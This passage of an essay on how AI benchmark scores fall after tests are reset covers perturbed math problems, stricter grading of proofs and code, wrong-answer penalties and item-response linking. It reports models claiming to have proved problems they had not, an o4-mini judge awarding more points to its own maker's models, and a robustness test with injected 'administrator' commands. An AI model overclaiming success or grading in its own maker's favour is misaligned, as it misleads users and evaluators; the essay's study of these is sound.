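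MMLU-Pro does seem to require more reasoning than MMLU, though. Working step by step improved GPT-4o's results on MMLU-Pro by 19%, whereas most models did better on MMLU when they answered immediately. The extra options in MMLU-Pro were also plausible, unlike the cities. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) adds even more plausible options to MMLU-Pro.

### School and competition mathematics with small changes

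Mathematics allows a cleaner test of memorization because researchers can change the numbers in a problem without changing the method. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing the names, which made little difference. Most models scored higher on the original problems than on a typical set of variants, as one would expect if some of the originals had been in their training data. For GPT-4o the difference was negligible.

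Mirzadeh and colleagues also argue that a pupil with genuine understanding wouldn't vary as much as the models did across the 50 sets, where the gap between best and worst was more than 12 points for one model and around 15 for another. But a pupil who understands the problems but makes careless slips would vary like this. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, luck alone gives scores on sets of 100 problems a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically be about 18 points apart. The spread therefore shows that the models were unreliable, but it doesn't show that they were matching patterns.

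Another change makes the problem harder by adding steps. For example, a 60-minute call at $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 after that costs $31. If the price drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, the call costs $24, and a 25% discount on bills over $10 brings it to $18. All models got worse as clauses were added.

The other adds a remark that doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and got 185. One small model's score fell by over 65% on questions like this, and even the score of o1-preview, a leading model at the time, fell considerably. The remark adds no step to the problem, so the most likely explanation is that models learned to use every number they are given, because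 nearly every number matters in the school problems they were trained on. This explanation supports the critics.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating memory from difficulty. It takes 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, and adds two new versions of each: one with a simple change that leaves the original method valid, and one with a hard change that alters only a few words but makes the original method fail.

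| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

MetaMath solved 32% of the original problems from MATH's public training set and 5% of those from the test set. After a simple change to the problems, it solved between 7% and 8% of both, which suggests that its higher score on the training problems came mostly from memorisation. The reasoning models at the top of the table lost almost nothing on simple changes, so they had not just memorised answers.

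Their scores fall on hard changes because the problems are more difficult and because the models apply memorised methods that no longer work. In one problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give talks. The chance that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the talks have an order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. Only a third of the possible orders put the middle person second, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated this as the original problem and answered 1/12. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to memorised methods of this kind. The sample is small, so the true figures could be quite different, but it suggests that memorisation explains a substantial minority of the failures and greater difficulty explains much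 of the rest.

Showing a model the original problem with its solution helped on some hard versions but misled the model on others. The net gain was under 5% for most models.

Newer models still score lower on altered problems, though less evenly. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reports some drop on GSM-Symbolic for every recent model it covers. Arithmetic is no longer the obstacle at this level. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) finds that models that wrote and ran a program for each problem were less robust than those that reasoned in words, probably because a program carries out a misreading of the problem exactly.

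In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) tested four models, the strongest of them OpenAI's o4-mini, on 4,473 variants of the same 100 school problems. The stronger models coped well with paraphrase, typing errors and odd layout. When a problem rested on an impossible premise, all four models calculated an answer instead of objecting. They did reliably refuse questions with missing information or invented evidence, so eight years after SQuAD 2.0, the problem of recognising unanswerable questions is only partly solved.

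All four also did badly when the prompt contained conflicting instructions, but that result is less clear. The added text ranged from mild suggestions to commands in an administrator's name, and the correct response under the answer key was to ignore it. But if a user adds an instruction to a request, following it may be the right thing to do.

More drastic changes produce larger differences between models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 transformations, including ciphers and reversed text, to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Most closed commercial models held up well, though Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%. Two open-weight models lost 53% and 47% on average. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives an example in which experts edited an olympiad problem without changing its answer, and the success rate of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B fell from 70%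 to 20%. This is a single problem, presumably chosen for its striking effect. All these studies came out before the flagship models of autumn 2026, so they don't show how much the newest models lose.

### A change that raised scores

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. The models had to list every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks and began to fail at around eight, and its accuracy soon fell to zero as disks were added. Supplying the procedure in the prompt did not help.

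In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply mostly written by the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) asked models for a short program that prints the moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models solved the 15-disk puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves, with "very high accuracy". Lawsen ran only a few trials, so the exact rate is uncertain, but it is clearly above zero.

The limit on reply length doesn't explain the original failures. A move takes about ten tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, so the 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 disks, and eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and argues that models often stop because the list of moves is getting long, quoting one that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

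Occasional wrong moves would account for a good part of the collapse. Suppose a model gets the whole list of moves right 95% of the time with five disks, and is equally accurate on every move. Its chance of a perfect list is then 66% with eight disks, 18% with ten, and about 0.1% with twelve. Scores can therefore fall steeply to zero without any sudden breakdown in reasoning. The real collapse seems to have come somewhat earlier than these figures predict, though, so occasional wrong moves may not explain all of it.

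Neither version is clearly the right test. Lawsen's result is weak evidence of reasoning because the program for Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise that a model can write from memory. Writing out a long list of moves tests whether a model can keep going without mistakes, but a person with a computer would not do it by hand. Whether that skill matters depends on whether the harness lets the model run its own program to produce the list.

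Lawsen's other objection concerns River Crossing, in which actors and their agents must cross a river without any actor being left with a rival's agent. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the original study counted these cases as failures. The mistake is embarrassing but changes little, because the models already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of the puzzle are rare on the web and seldom appeared in the models' training data. If that is right, River Crossing is better evidence for the critics than Tower of Hanoi is.

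### Why scores fall, and which view gains

Scores fall on GSM-Symbolic's questions with added clauses, on longer Tower of Hanoi puzzles and, in part, on MMLU-Pro because the tasks are harder. These drops fit best with the view that the trend is real, since scores on a harder exam should start lower. They support the ARC Prize Foundation's view only if untrained people still find the new task easy, as they did with HellaSwag. They also don't show that people who set problems have a lasting advantage, because models can now make problems harder themselves. *BenchEvolver* automatically turns tasks from two coding benchmarks into harder ones that challenge even the model that generated them. Training a small OpenAI model on both the original and the harder tasks raised its scores on two other sets of coding problems by 8.7 and 8.3 points, compared with about 5 and 6 points from the original tasks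 alone.

The critics' best evidence is that scores fall when a changed question makes a memorised answer useless, but the size of this effect depends heavily on the model. Memorised answers account for most of MetaMath's score and for no measurable part of o1-mini's on simple changes. Stronger models more often carry over a method or a habit, such as using every number in the question. That is still a failure of the general ability the score was supposed to measure, but a much narrower one than having learned the answers.

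Shipper's argument is strongest when information is missing from the prompt. Someone had written down what the software should do, and the score fell when the researchers removed that description. The drop shows a human lead only if a capable person could have worked out the missing details from the same short request, and often nobody could. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, judges that 29 of the 113 tasks in a benchmark called DeepSWE have prompts that leave out a requirement, even though the benchmark's makers wrote and reviewed them. One task asks for a flag that shows whether a log window is following its newest entries. All 30 attempts that the auditors examined based the flag on the window's position instead, and all 30 failed. The prompt is probably at fault, since every attempt made the same reasonable guess.

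A reset can introduce faulty questions, and a fall in scores caused by them supports none of the four views. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write extra wrong answers for MMLU-Pro, reviewers found 1,953 options on the old MMLU questions that were marked wrong but were right. They removed these options, but in a quicker reset the errors might have stayed in and made the reported fall larger. The effect can be estimated for SQuAD 2.0, where Rajpurkar and colleagues found that 7% of a sample of questions labelled unanswerable did have an answer. Questions with that label make up about half of the test, so a perfect reader would lose three to four points to these errors. The total fall in scores was almost 20 points.

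## How far do scores fall when only the grading changes?

Changing a prompt or task requires running the models again, but when researchers change only the grading, they can re-mark the same answers, so any difference in the score comes from the grading. That difference can be large. In one study, human experts gave a model's mathematical proofs 0.9 points out of 42, and a language model gave the same proofs 19.5. A lower score matters more if the new standard is closer to what users need and graders can apply it consistently.

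### Requiring success every time

One simple change to the grading is to require repeated success. If attempts are independent, a model that completes a task 90% of the time has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of completing it eight times in a row, but an almost 100% chance of completing it at least once in eight attempts. One success may be enough for a programmer who can see at once whether the code works, while a company that lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised needs every attempt to succeed.

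The chance of failure grows with each step of a job, as it does in the long lists of Tower of Hanoi moves. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't repair mistakes has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%.

Real attempts are rarely independent, though. A model that always solves nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth also scores 90%, and would still score 90% if the benchmark required eight successes on each task. The size of the fall therefore helps to separate inconsistency from inability, which a single run can't do. Senior SWE-Bench, Snorkel AI's coding test, now reports how often a model succeeds on one attempt, on at least one of three, and on all three. Ehrenberg reports that three models tied on single attempts in July 2026, but Claude Fable 5 led on both other measures.

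### Jumps that come from the metric

Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% more than doubles the score for the whole job. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues used this kind of effect to explain "emergent abilities", which seem to be absent in small language models and then appear suddenly in larger ones. According to the summary of their argument in *Brain in a Vat* (2023), steady progress in some quantity *x* looks sudden if the metric is *x*ⁿ and researchers test only a few models along the curve.

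Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If accuracy per token rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 99% across four models, the score rises from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 90%. Someone who saw only the scores might think the ability appeared around the third model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same contrast in real results, where exact-match scores jump while the probabilities models assign to individual tokens improve smoothly.

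Other researchers dispute how much this explains. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that some jumps remain after the change of metric, such as in modular arithmetic and French–English translation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that a smooth metric can improve when the ability doesn't. It considers the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to each option, so lower is better. On a four-option test with the right answers spread evenly, a model that always puts 100% on option A averages 1.5. A model that always puts 25% on every option averages half that, 0.75, although it doesn't use the question either.

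A telephone number with nine of its ten digits correct is useless, so the steep curve may be the better guide to usefulness and the smooth one to the pace of progress. When a benchmark is reset, all-or-nothing grading can push scores close to zero and then make them recover rapidly, even if the models improve at a constant rate. Squaring the action count, as ARC-AGI-3 does, has a similar but milder effect.

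### From final answers to full proofs

Most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, which a model can sometimes reach by a faulty argument. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on the six proof problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Each model tried each problem four times, and two experts marked each proof out of seven points. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%, and seven of the eleven scored below 5%. At the time, leading models matched top human contestants on AIME, where only the final answer counts.

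That fall overstates the effect of the grading, because USAMO problems are also harder than AIME problems. In a cleaner comparison from the same study, three language models marked the same proofs again, given the marking scheme and a correct solution. The table shows five of the eleven results, as average points out of 42.

| Proofs by | Human experts | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
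| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 | 19.3 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 21.3 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |

The experts put QwQ near the bottom, while o3-mini ranked it first of all eleven. Petrov and colleagues think o3-mini ranked it so highly because its solutions are simple and easy to follow. If o3-mini alone had done the grading, all these models would have received about half marks. o4-mini matched the experts most closely, but it awarded 41.3% more points to proofs by models from OpenAI, its own maker.

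The experts' grade is closer to what a mathematician needs. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, so a reader had to find the error without any warning. But the experts' marking also had a weakness. They marked five models, including the four best, later than the others, when the solutions were no longer fully anonymous. This is unlikely to explain gaps as large as the one between 12.6 and 0.9.

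Automated graders still fall short of experts on difficult cases. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted subtle errors in correct solutions to the same six problems and had two experts mark the resulting 48 proofs. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. The experts reached 0.76 with each other. They gave the same mark on 58% of proofs and came within one point on 85%, so even expert marks have some noise. The models stayed below 0.70 when they had the solution and marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53 when they had neither.

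As graders, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B gave between 1.4 and 2.2 points too many out of seven, while DeepSeek V4 Flash was slightly too strict. Ospanov and colleagues raised Gemini's agreement from 0.45 to 0.63 by having a model write an argument for every possible mark from 0 to 7 and then judge the arguments. But the method needs a correct solution to compare with, which nobody has for a new theorem.

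Proofs are easier to grade on a coarser scale. According to *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), cheap models mark proofs pass or fail as accurately as the leading models when they have a reference solution. In a similar study without reference solutions, cheap judges were about 10% less accurate. Much of a grader's skill therefore seems to be working out what a correct proof would look like.

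Human experts also have trouble applying the threshold for an acceptable proof. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, the organisers of a test of research-level proofs paid specialists to spend two days grading at Harvard. Proofs passed if their flaws were minor and easy to patch, much as journals accept papers "with minor revisions". Some proofs were borderline, so the final scores were slightly uncertain.

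By 2026 the low olympiad scores were out of date. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Benchmarks* that MathArena, the evaluation platform they run, has retired USAMO 2026 and its other competition benchmarks because of saturation and possible contamination. This supports the view that the trend is real, since later models mostly overcame the large weakness that proof grading exposed in the models of early 2025.

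MathArena now has models write proofs for research mathematics in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the right final answer to 91.5% of its research questions but produced valid Lean proofs for only 35.8% of its formal statements. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.1% and 47.2%, which put it behind GPT-6.1 Sol on final answers but ahead on proofs. Grading explains only part of these gaps, because the two sets contain different questions and writing Lean is a separate skill. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that Opus 5.5 benefits from being better at coding.

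A Lean proof spares the reader most of the checking, but requiring one is a stricter standard than a journal's, since a correct proof in ordinary English would score nothing. A reviewer also keeps only statements whose proofs can reasonably be written in Lean. Without that selection, the models would score close to zero.

### From passing tests to a maintainer's approval

SWE-bench Verified counts a bug as fixed if the hidden tests pass. In an open-source project, a maintainer also has to agree to merge the proposed change, called a pull request (PR), into the main code. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 changes by five AI models. Nearly all of these changes had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know which changes came from AI.

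The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted years before, and this time they accepted only 68%. All 47 pass the tests, so the new grading lowered the human baseline by 32 points as well. Some of that drop is noise, because maintainers differ in taste and were reviewing old problems without their usual automated checks. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68.

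The models' acceptance rate was on average 34.9 points below their test score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterward. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and won approval on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The models' work was the same under both standards. The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke unrelated code or didn't fix the bug. The result was similar when METR counted a change as accepted if a maintainer considered it at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

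Approval is much closer to what a software project needs than a test result is, because someone has to maintain the code afterwards. But human contributors usually revise their work after a first review, and the models in the study had one attempt and no feedback. So METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so current models may do considerably better.

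The new grading also lowers estimates of how long a task a model can handle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. These figures are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks take people a similar amount of time, so METR had to extrapolate.

It is less clear that grading changes the rate of progress. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR included only models that had been the best of their time. Critics of benchmarks are right that a test score of 60% didn't mean a model could resolve 60% of real issues, but the study is much weaker evidence against the claim that models were improving.

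### Adding taste to correctness

Senior SWE-Bench tries to build a senior engineer's standards into automatic grading. To earn the "basic" score, a solution must pass behavioural tests, some of which an AI agent writes to suit that solution. To earn the "tasteful" score, it must also meet a rubric for the task, avoid bloat, follow the project's conventions and compare reasonably well with an expert's solution. Language models judge the criteria that tests can't check.

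The choice of score can reverse a ranking. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) gives results for 7 July in which GPT-5.5 was ten points ahead of Fable 5 on the basic score but 13 points behind on the tasteful score. The results changed after Snorkel AI revised its method on 30 July. The table compares the July results with those on Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* page in late November, and adds the share of basic solutions that also passed on taste.

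| Model | Basic, 7 July | Tasteful, 7 July | Share | Basic, November | Tasteful, November | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% | 53.7% | 34.7% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 44% | 50.5% | 28.0% | 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% | 52.6% | 29.5% | 56% |

GPT-5.5's basic score fell slightly the second time, but its tasteful score nearly doubled. Between the two runs, Snorkel AI had replaced a single judge with a panel of two, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A single Anthropic judge may have scored OpenAI's style too low, and Ehrenberg says the panel should reduce that bias. That can't be the whole explanation, because the number of attempts and the set of tasks also changed, and the panel graded slightly more harshly overall. Still, the early impression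 that GPT-5.5 wrote working code with very little taste now looks much less certain.

On 30 July, Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 34.7%, or 33 of 95 tasks. All three solved 13 tasks tastefully, and 55 tasks were solved tastefully by at least one of them. If their successes had been independent, the expected numbers would be about 4 and 69, so the models tended to succeed on the same tasks but also differed in strengths or luck. By late November, Opus 5.5 led with 39.3%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 36.8%. Their basic scores were 61.8% and 60.0%, so the taste requirements lowered each score by more than 20 points. With 95 tasks, the standard error of a score near 35% can be as much as five points, so the order of the top few models is uncertain.

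Luu, in *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, examines the version with a single judge and doubts that its scores mean much. One objection is to its sharp cut-offs, such as failing a solution for bloat if it has at least twice as many lines as the expert's. GLM-5.2 passed one task with 121 lines to the expert's 61, and would have failed with one more. On another task, where the expert changed a single line, Opus 4.7 spread what looks like the same fix over several lines for readability and failed. Luu would prefer a score that declines gradually with length, but admits that any such formula would also be arbitrary.

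Luu also had an agent repeat the grading ten times for each of the public solutions by GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8. With the same judge and code, the verdict on taste differed from the official one 23% of the time. Most of these differences came from the comparison with the expert's solution. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge instead, fewer than half as many solutions passed. Snorkel AI reports that its panel is more consistent, and it calibrated the thresholds against human reviewers, but two judges can share a bias.

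Maintainers in METR's study rejected working code for poor quality, so Snorkel AI is right to measure more than whether code passes tests. Judging quality by closeness to one expert's solution is more doubtful, much as with Every's rubric. Snorkel AI gives no score for other human engineers, so a tasteful score of 39% doesn't show how far models are behind people. Some engineers would presumably fail too, since METR's study found that maintainers turned down almost a third of the human changes.

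Plain tests can also skew scores. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, engineers found that 9.4% of the tasks had tests too lax to catch incomplete work, while AI agents checking the same benchmark flagged 4.1%. Dropping the taste requirements would remove one source of disagreement but let more bad code through.

### Taking points off for wrong answers

Most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for no answer, so a model can only gain by guessing. In September 2025 Kalai and colleagues argued for subtracting points for wrong answers instead. In a made-up example, two models face 100 questions. One answers them all and gets 60 right. The other gets 55 right and 5 wrong, and says it doesn't know the remaining 40. The first model leads by 60 to 55 if only right answers count, but the second leads by 50 to 20 if each wrong answer loses a point.

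The size of the penalty determines when a guess is worthwhile. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs *c*, a model gains on average from answering only if its chance of being right exceeds

*c* / (1 + *c*)

The threshold is 50% with a penalty of one point and 75% with a penalty of three. The penalty should depend on how much harm a wrong answer does, so it should be larger for medical advice than for a pub quiz.

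MathArena's BrokenArXiv benchmark rewards the same caution without subtracting points. Each task is to prove a statement that a recent paper has disproved. The model gets 3 points for saying that the statement is false, 2 for admitting that it can't prove it, 1 for proving something else without saying so, and 0 for claiming to have proved it. A model that always admitted it couldn't prove the statement would score 66.7%.

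GPT-6 Astra's results on the August 2026 edition show how much the score depends on these values. Dekoninck and colleagues report that in 168 responses, the model never claimed to have proved a false statement. It identified the statement as false in 77 and said it couldn't find a proof in the other 91. These responses score about 82% under the benchmark's point system. They would score 46% if only identifying the statement as false earned credit, and 100% if avoiding a false claim of proof were enough for full credit.

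The grading is unusually dependable because the judge doesn't have to check difficult mathematics. The statement is false, so any claimed proof must be wrong, and the judge only has to recognise what the model claims. That is much easier than deciding how many points out of seven a flawed proof deserves, or whether code is tasteful. The judge agreed with a human on 95 of 100 responses, and the human was wrong in three of the five disagreements.

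The standard is also useful in practice, because checking proofs takes mathematicians a lot of time and a model that admits failure saves them that work. It has to be paired with a measure of success, since a model that always admitted failure would be safe but useless. In October 2026 Gemini 4 Argon answered 83.0% of MathArena's final-answer questions correctly, slightly more than Opus 5.5's 79.8%. On BrokenArXiv it scored 39.8%, far below the score for always admitting failure, while Opus 5.5 scored 77.8%. Someone who can easily check a model's answers might choose either, but Opus 5.5 is the safer choice for someone who can't.

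## Can scores before and after a reset be put on one scale?

A model that scores 98% on one test and 12% on its replacement hasn't necessarily lost any ability. School examiners face the same problem when they compare pupils who sat different papers. They often use an item response model, a formula that gives the chance of success on a task from the test-taker's ability and the task's difficulty. AI researchers have borrowed the method to put scores from old and new benchmarks on one scale.

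### Ability minus difficulty

The simplest version is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. A model with an ability of 4 succeeds on 1 / (1 + exp(−4)) = 98% of tasks with a difficulty of 0, but on only 1 / (1 + exp(2)) = 12% of tasks with a difficulty of 6. Switching from the easier tasks to the harder ones resets the score, lowering it by 86 points, while the model's ability stays at 4.

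The table applies the formula to four invented models, each two units better than the one before.

| Ability | Old test (difficulty 0) | New test (difficulty 6) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 0.03% |
| 0 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 98% | 12% |

By the fourth model, progress appears to have almost stopped on the old test but to have just taken off on the new one.

### Linking two tests

In practice, nobody knows the models' abilities or the tasks' difficulties in advance. If one group of models takes the old test and another takes the new one, low scores on the new test could mean harder tasks or weaker models. Linking removes this ambiguity by having some models take both tests or by putting some of the same tasks in both.

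A model's score *p* on a test can be converted to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which under the formula equals the model's ability minus the test's difficulty. For a model that took both tests, subtracting its log-odds on the new test from its log-odds on the old one cancels the ability and leaves the difference in difficulty. If the formula is right, every such model should give about the same answer.

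One way to check is to use scores on MATH-Perturb, a set of competition problems that researchers altered so that the original method fails. The last column relies on the simplifying assumption that all the problems in a version are equally hard.

| Model | Original | Hard change | Fall in points | Difference in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 78.5% | 15.8 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 78.1% | 14.4 | 1.2 |
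| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 39.4% | 27.6 | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 38.7% | 25.8 | 1.1 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 5.7% | 15.5 | 1.5 |

GPT-4o lost almost twice as many points as Gemini, yet both losses correspond to nearly the same difference in difficulty. With only 279 problems, chance could explain the remaining variation. MetaMath also fits the pattern, but its result is weak support because much of its original score came from memorised answers. It had already lost 1.2 units after the simple change, which left the original method valid, while the other four models lost 0.3 units or less.

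Tasks that appear in both tests can link their scores when the old models are no longer available. Suppose last year's best model solved 50% of these shared tasks and this year's best solves 88%. On a log-odds scale, the new model is two units more able. If it solves only 12% of the new tasks, those are four units harder than the shared ones. This calculation is reliable only if the shared tasks haven't leaked. If the new model is really only one unit better and reached 88% because it had seen some of the answers, the calculation overstates both the progress and the difficulty of the new tasks by one unit.

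Linking is least reliable just after a reset, because small differences in scores near zero become large differences in log-odds. When ARC-AGI-3 opened, the official scores ran from 0.10% to 0.50%. That gap of 0.4 percentage points is 1.6 units in log-odds, as much as the gap between 50% and 83%. Errors in the answer key cause a similar problem near the top, because they cap the score and the formula treats that cap as a limit in the model's ability.

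Linking also fails when the new test measures a different ability, as in MathArena's September results for research mathematics. The computer-checked proofs come out 3.0 units harder than the final-answer questions based on GPT-6.1 Sol's scores, but only 1.6 units harder based on Claude Opus 5.5's. Some of this gap may be noise, but the two models also rank in opposite order on the two tests, so no single difference in difficulty can explain both results. The proofs also draw on coding skill, which one number per model can't represent separately.

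### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied linking to much of the field at once. Their method underlies Epoch AI's combined index. It adds one term to the formula:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Each benchmark has its own slope, which depends on how much its tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

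The data consisted of 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because they contribute little to linking the benchmarks. About four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores were missing. A program then searched for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the available scores.

The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope. The researchers fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, a common-sense language test called WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with a slope of 1 where GPT-4 scored 50%, GPT-5 would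 score 74%.

The best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The trend continued as many saturated tests were replaced, which suggests that progress continues across resets, at least in the abilities these benchmarks cover.

Epoch's public index uses the same method with larger numbers. GPT-5 scores 150, and Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record at 174. The ratio of these scores is meaningless because the scale's zero point is set by convention.

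Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models scored far above zero. Epoch ran some of the tests itself under consistent conditions, but outside sources often used a different harness for each model, and the fit cannot separate the effect of a good harness from that of a good model. The choice of tests also affects the results. Because the method uses each benchmark's average score, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding information.

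### METR's time horizon

METR measures difficulty in a more concrete way, by how long a task takes people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours.) Each model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

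chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the task's length in human time, *k* sets how quickly success declines with length, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. This is an item response model that uses the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

Take an invented model with a horizon of four hours and *k* = 1:

| Length of task for a person | Chance of success |
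|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 89% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

The model's 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour. Both figures measure how long the tasks take people. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster.

A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

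Timing people helps after a reset because the human testers act as shared test-takers, which lets METR estimate how hard a new task is before any model has solved it. A scale based only on model results can't provide that estimate until some models score well above zero.

By May 2026, METR was warning that its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In the November update, Kinniment and colleagues used new, harder tasks with checkable answers, on which public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best horizon in March 2025 was about one hour, so reaching 27 hours 20 months later works out to a doubling every 4.2 months. That comparison is only approximate, because the two horizons were measured on different sets of tasks.

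The update also shows why models' abilities are getting harder to measure. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Longer tasks could measure abilities beyond that level, but people have to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

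### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Both scales put models in a plausible order. Order alone can't show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, because that requires comparing the sizes of improvements, and benchmarks have no natural unit for measuring them. If a benchmark includes many tasks of similar difficulty, models appear to leap when they reach that level, but the same improvement looks small if those tasks are left out.

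Putting benchmarks on a common scale doesn't remove the problem. The simple item response formula can also be written as

chance of success = strength / (strength + hardness)

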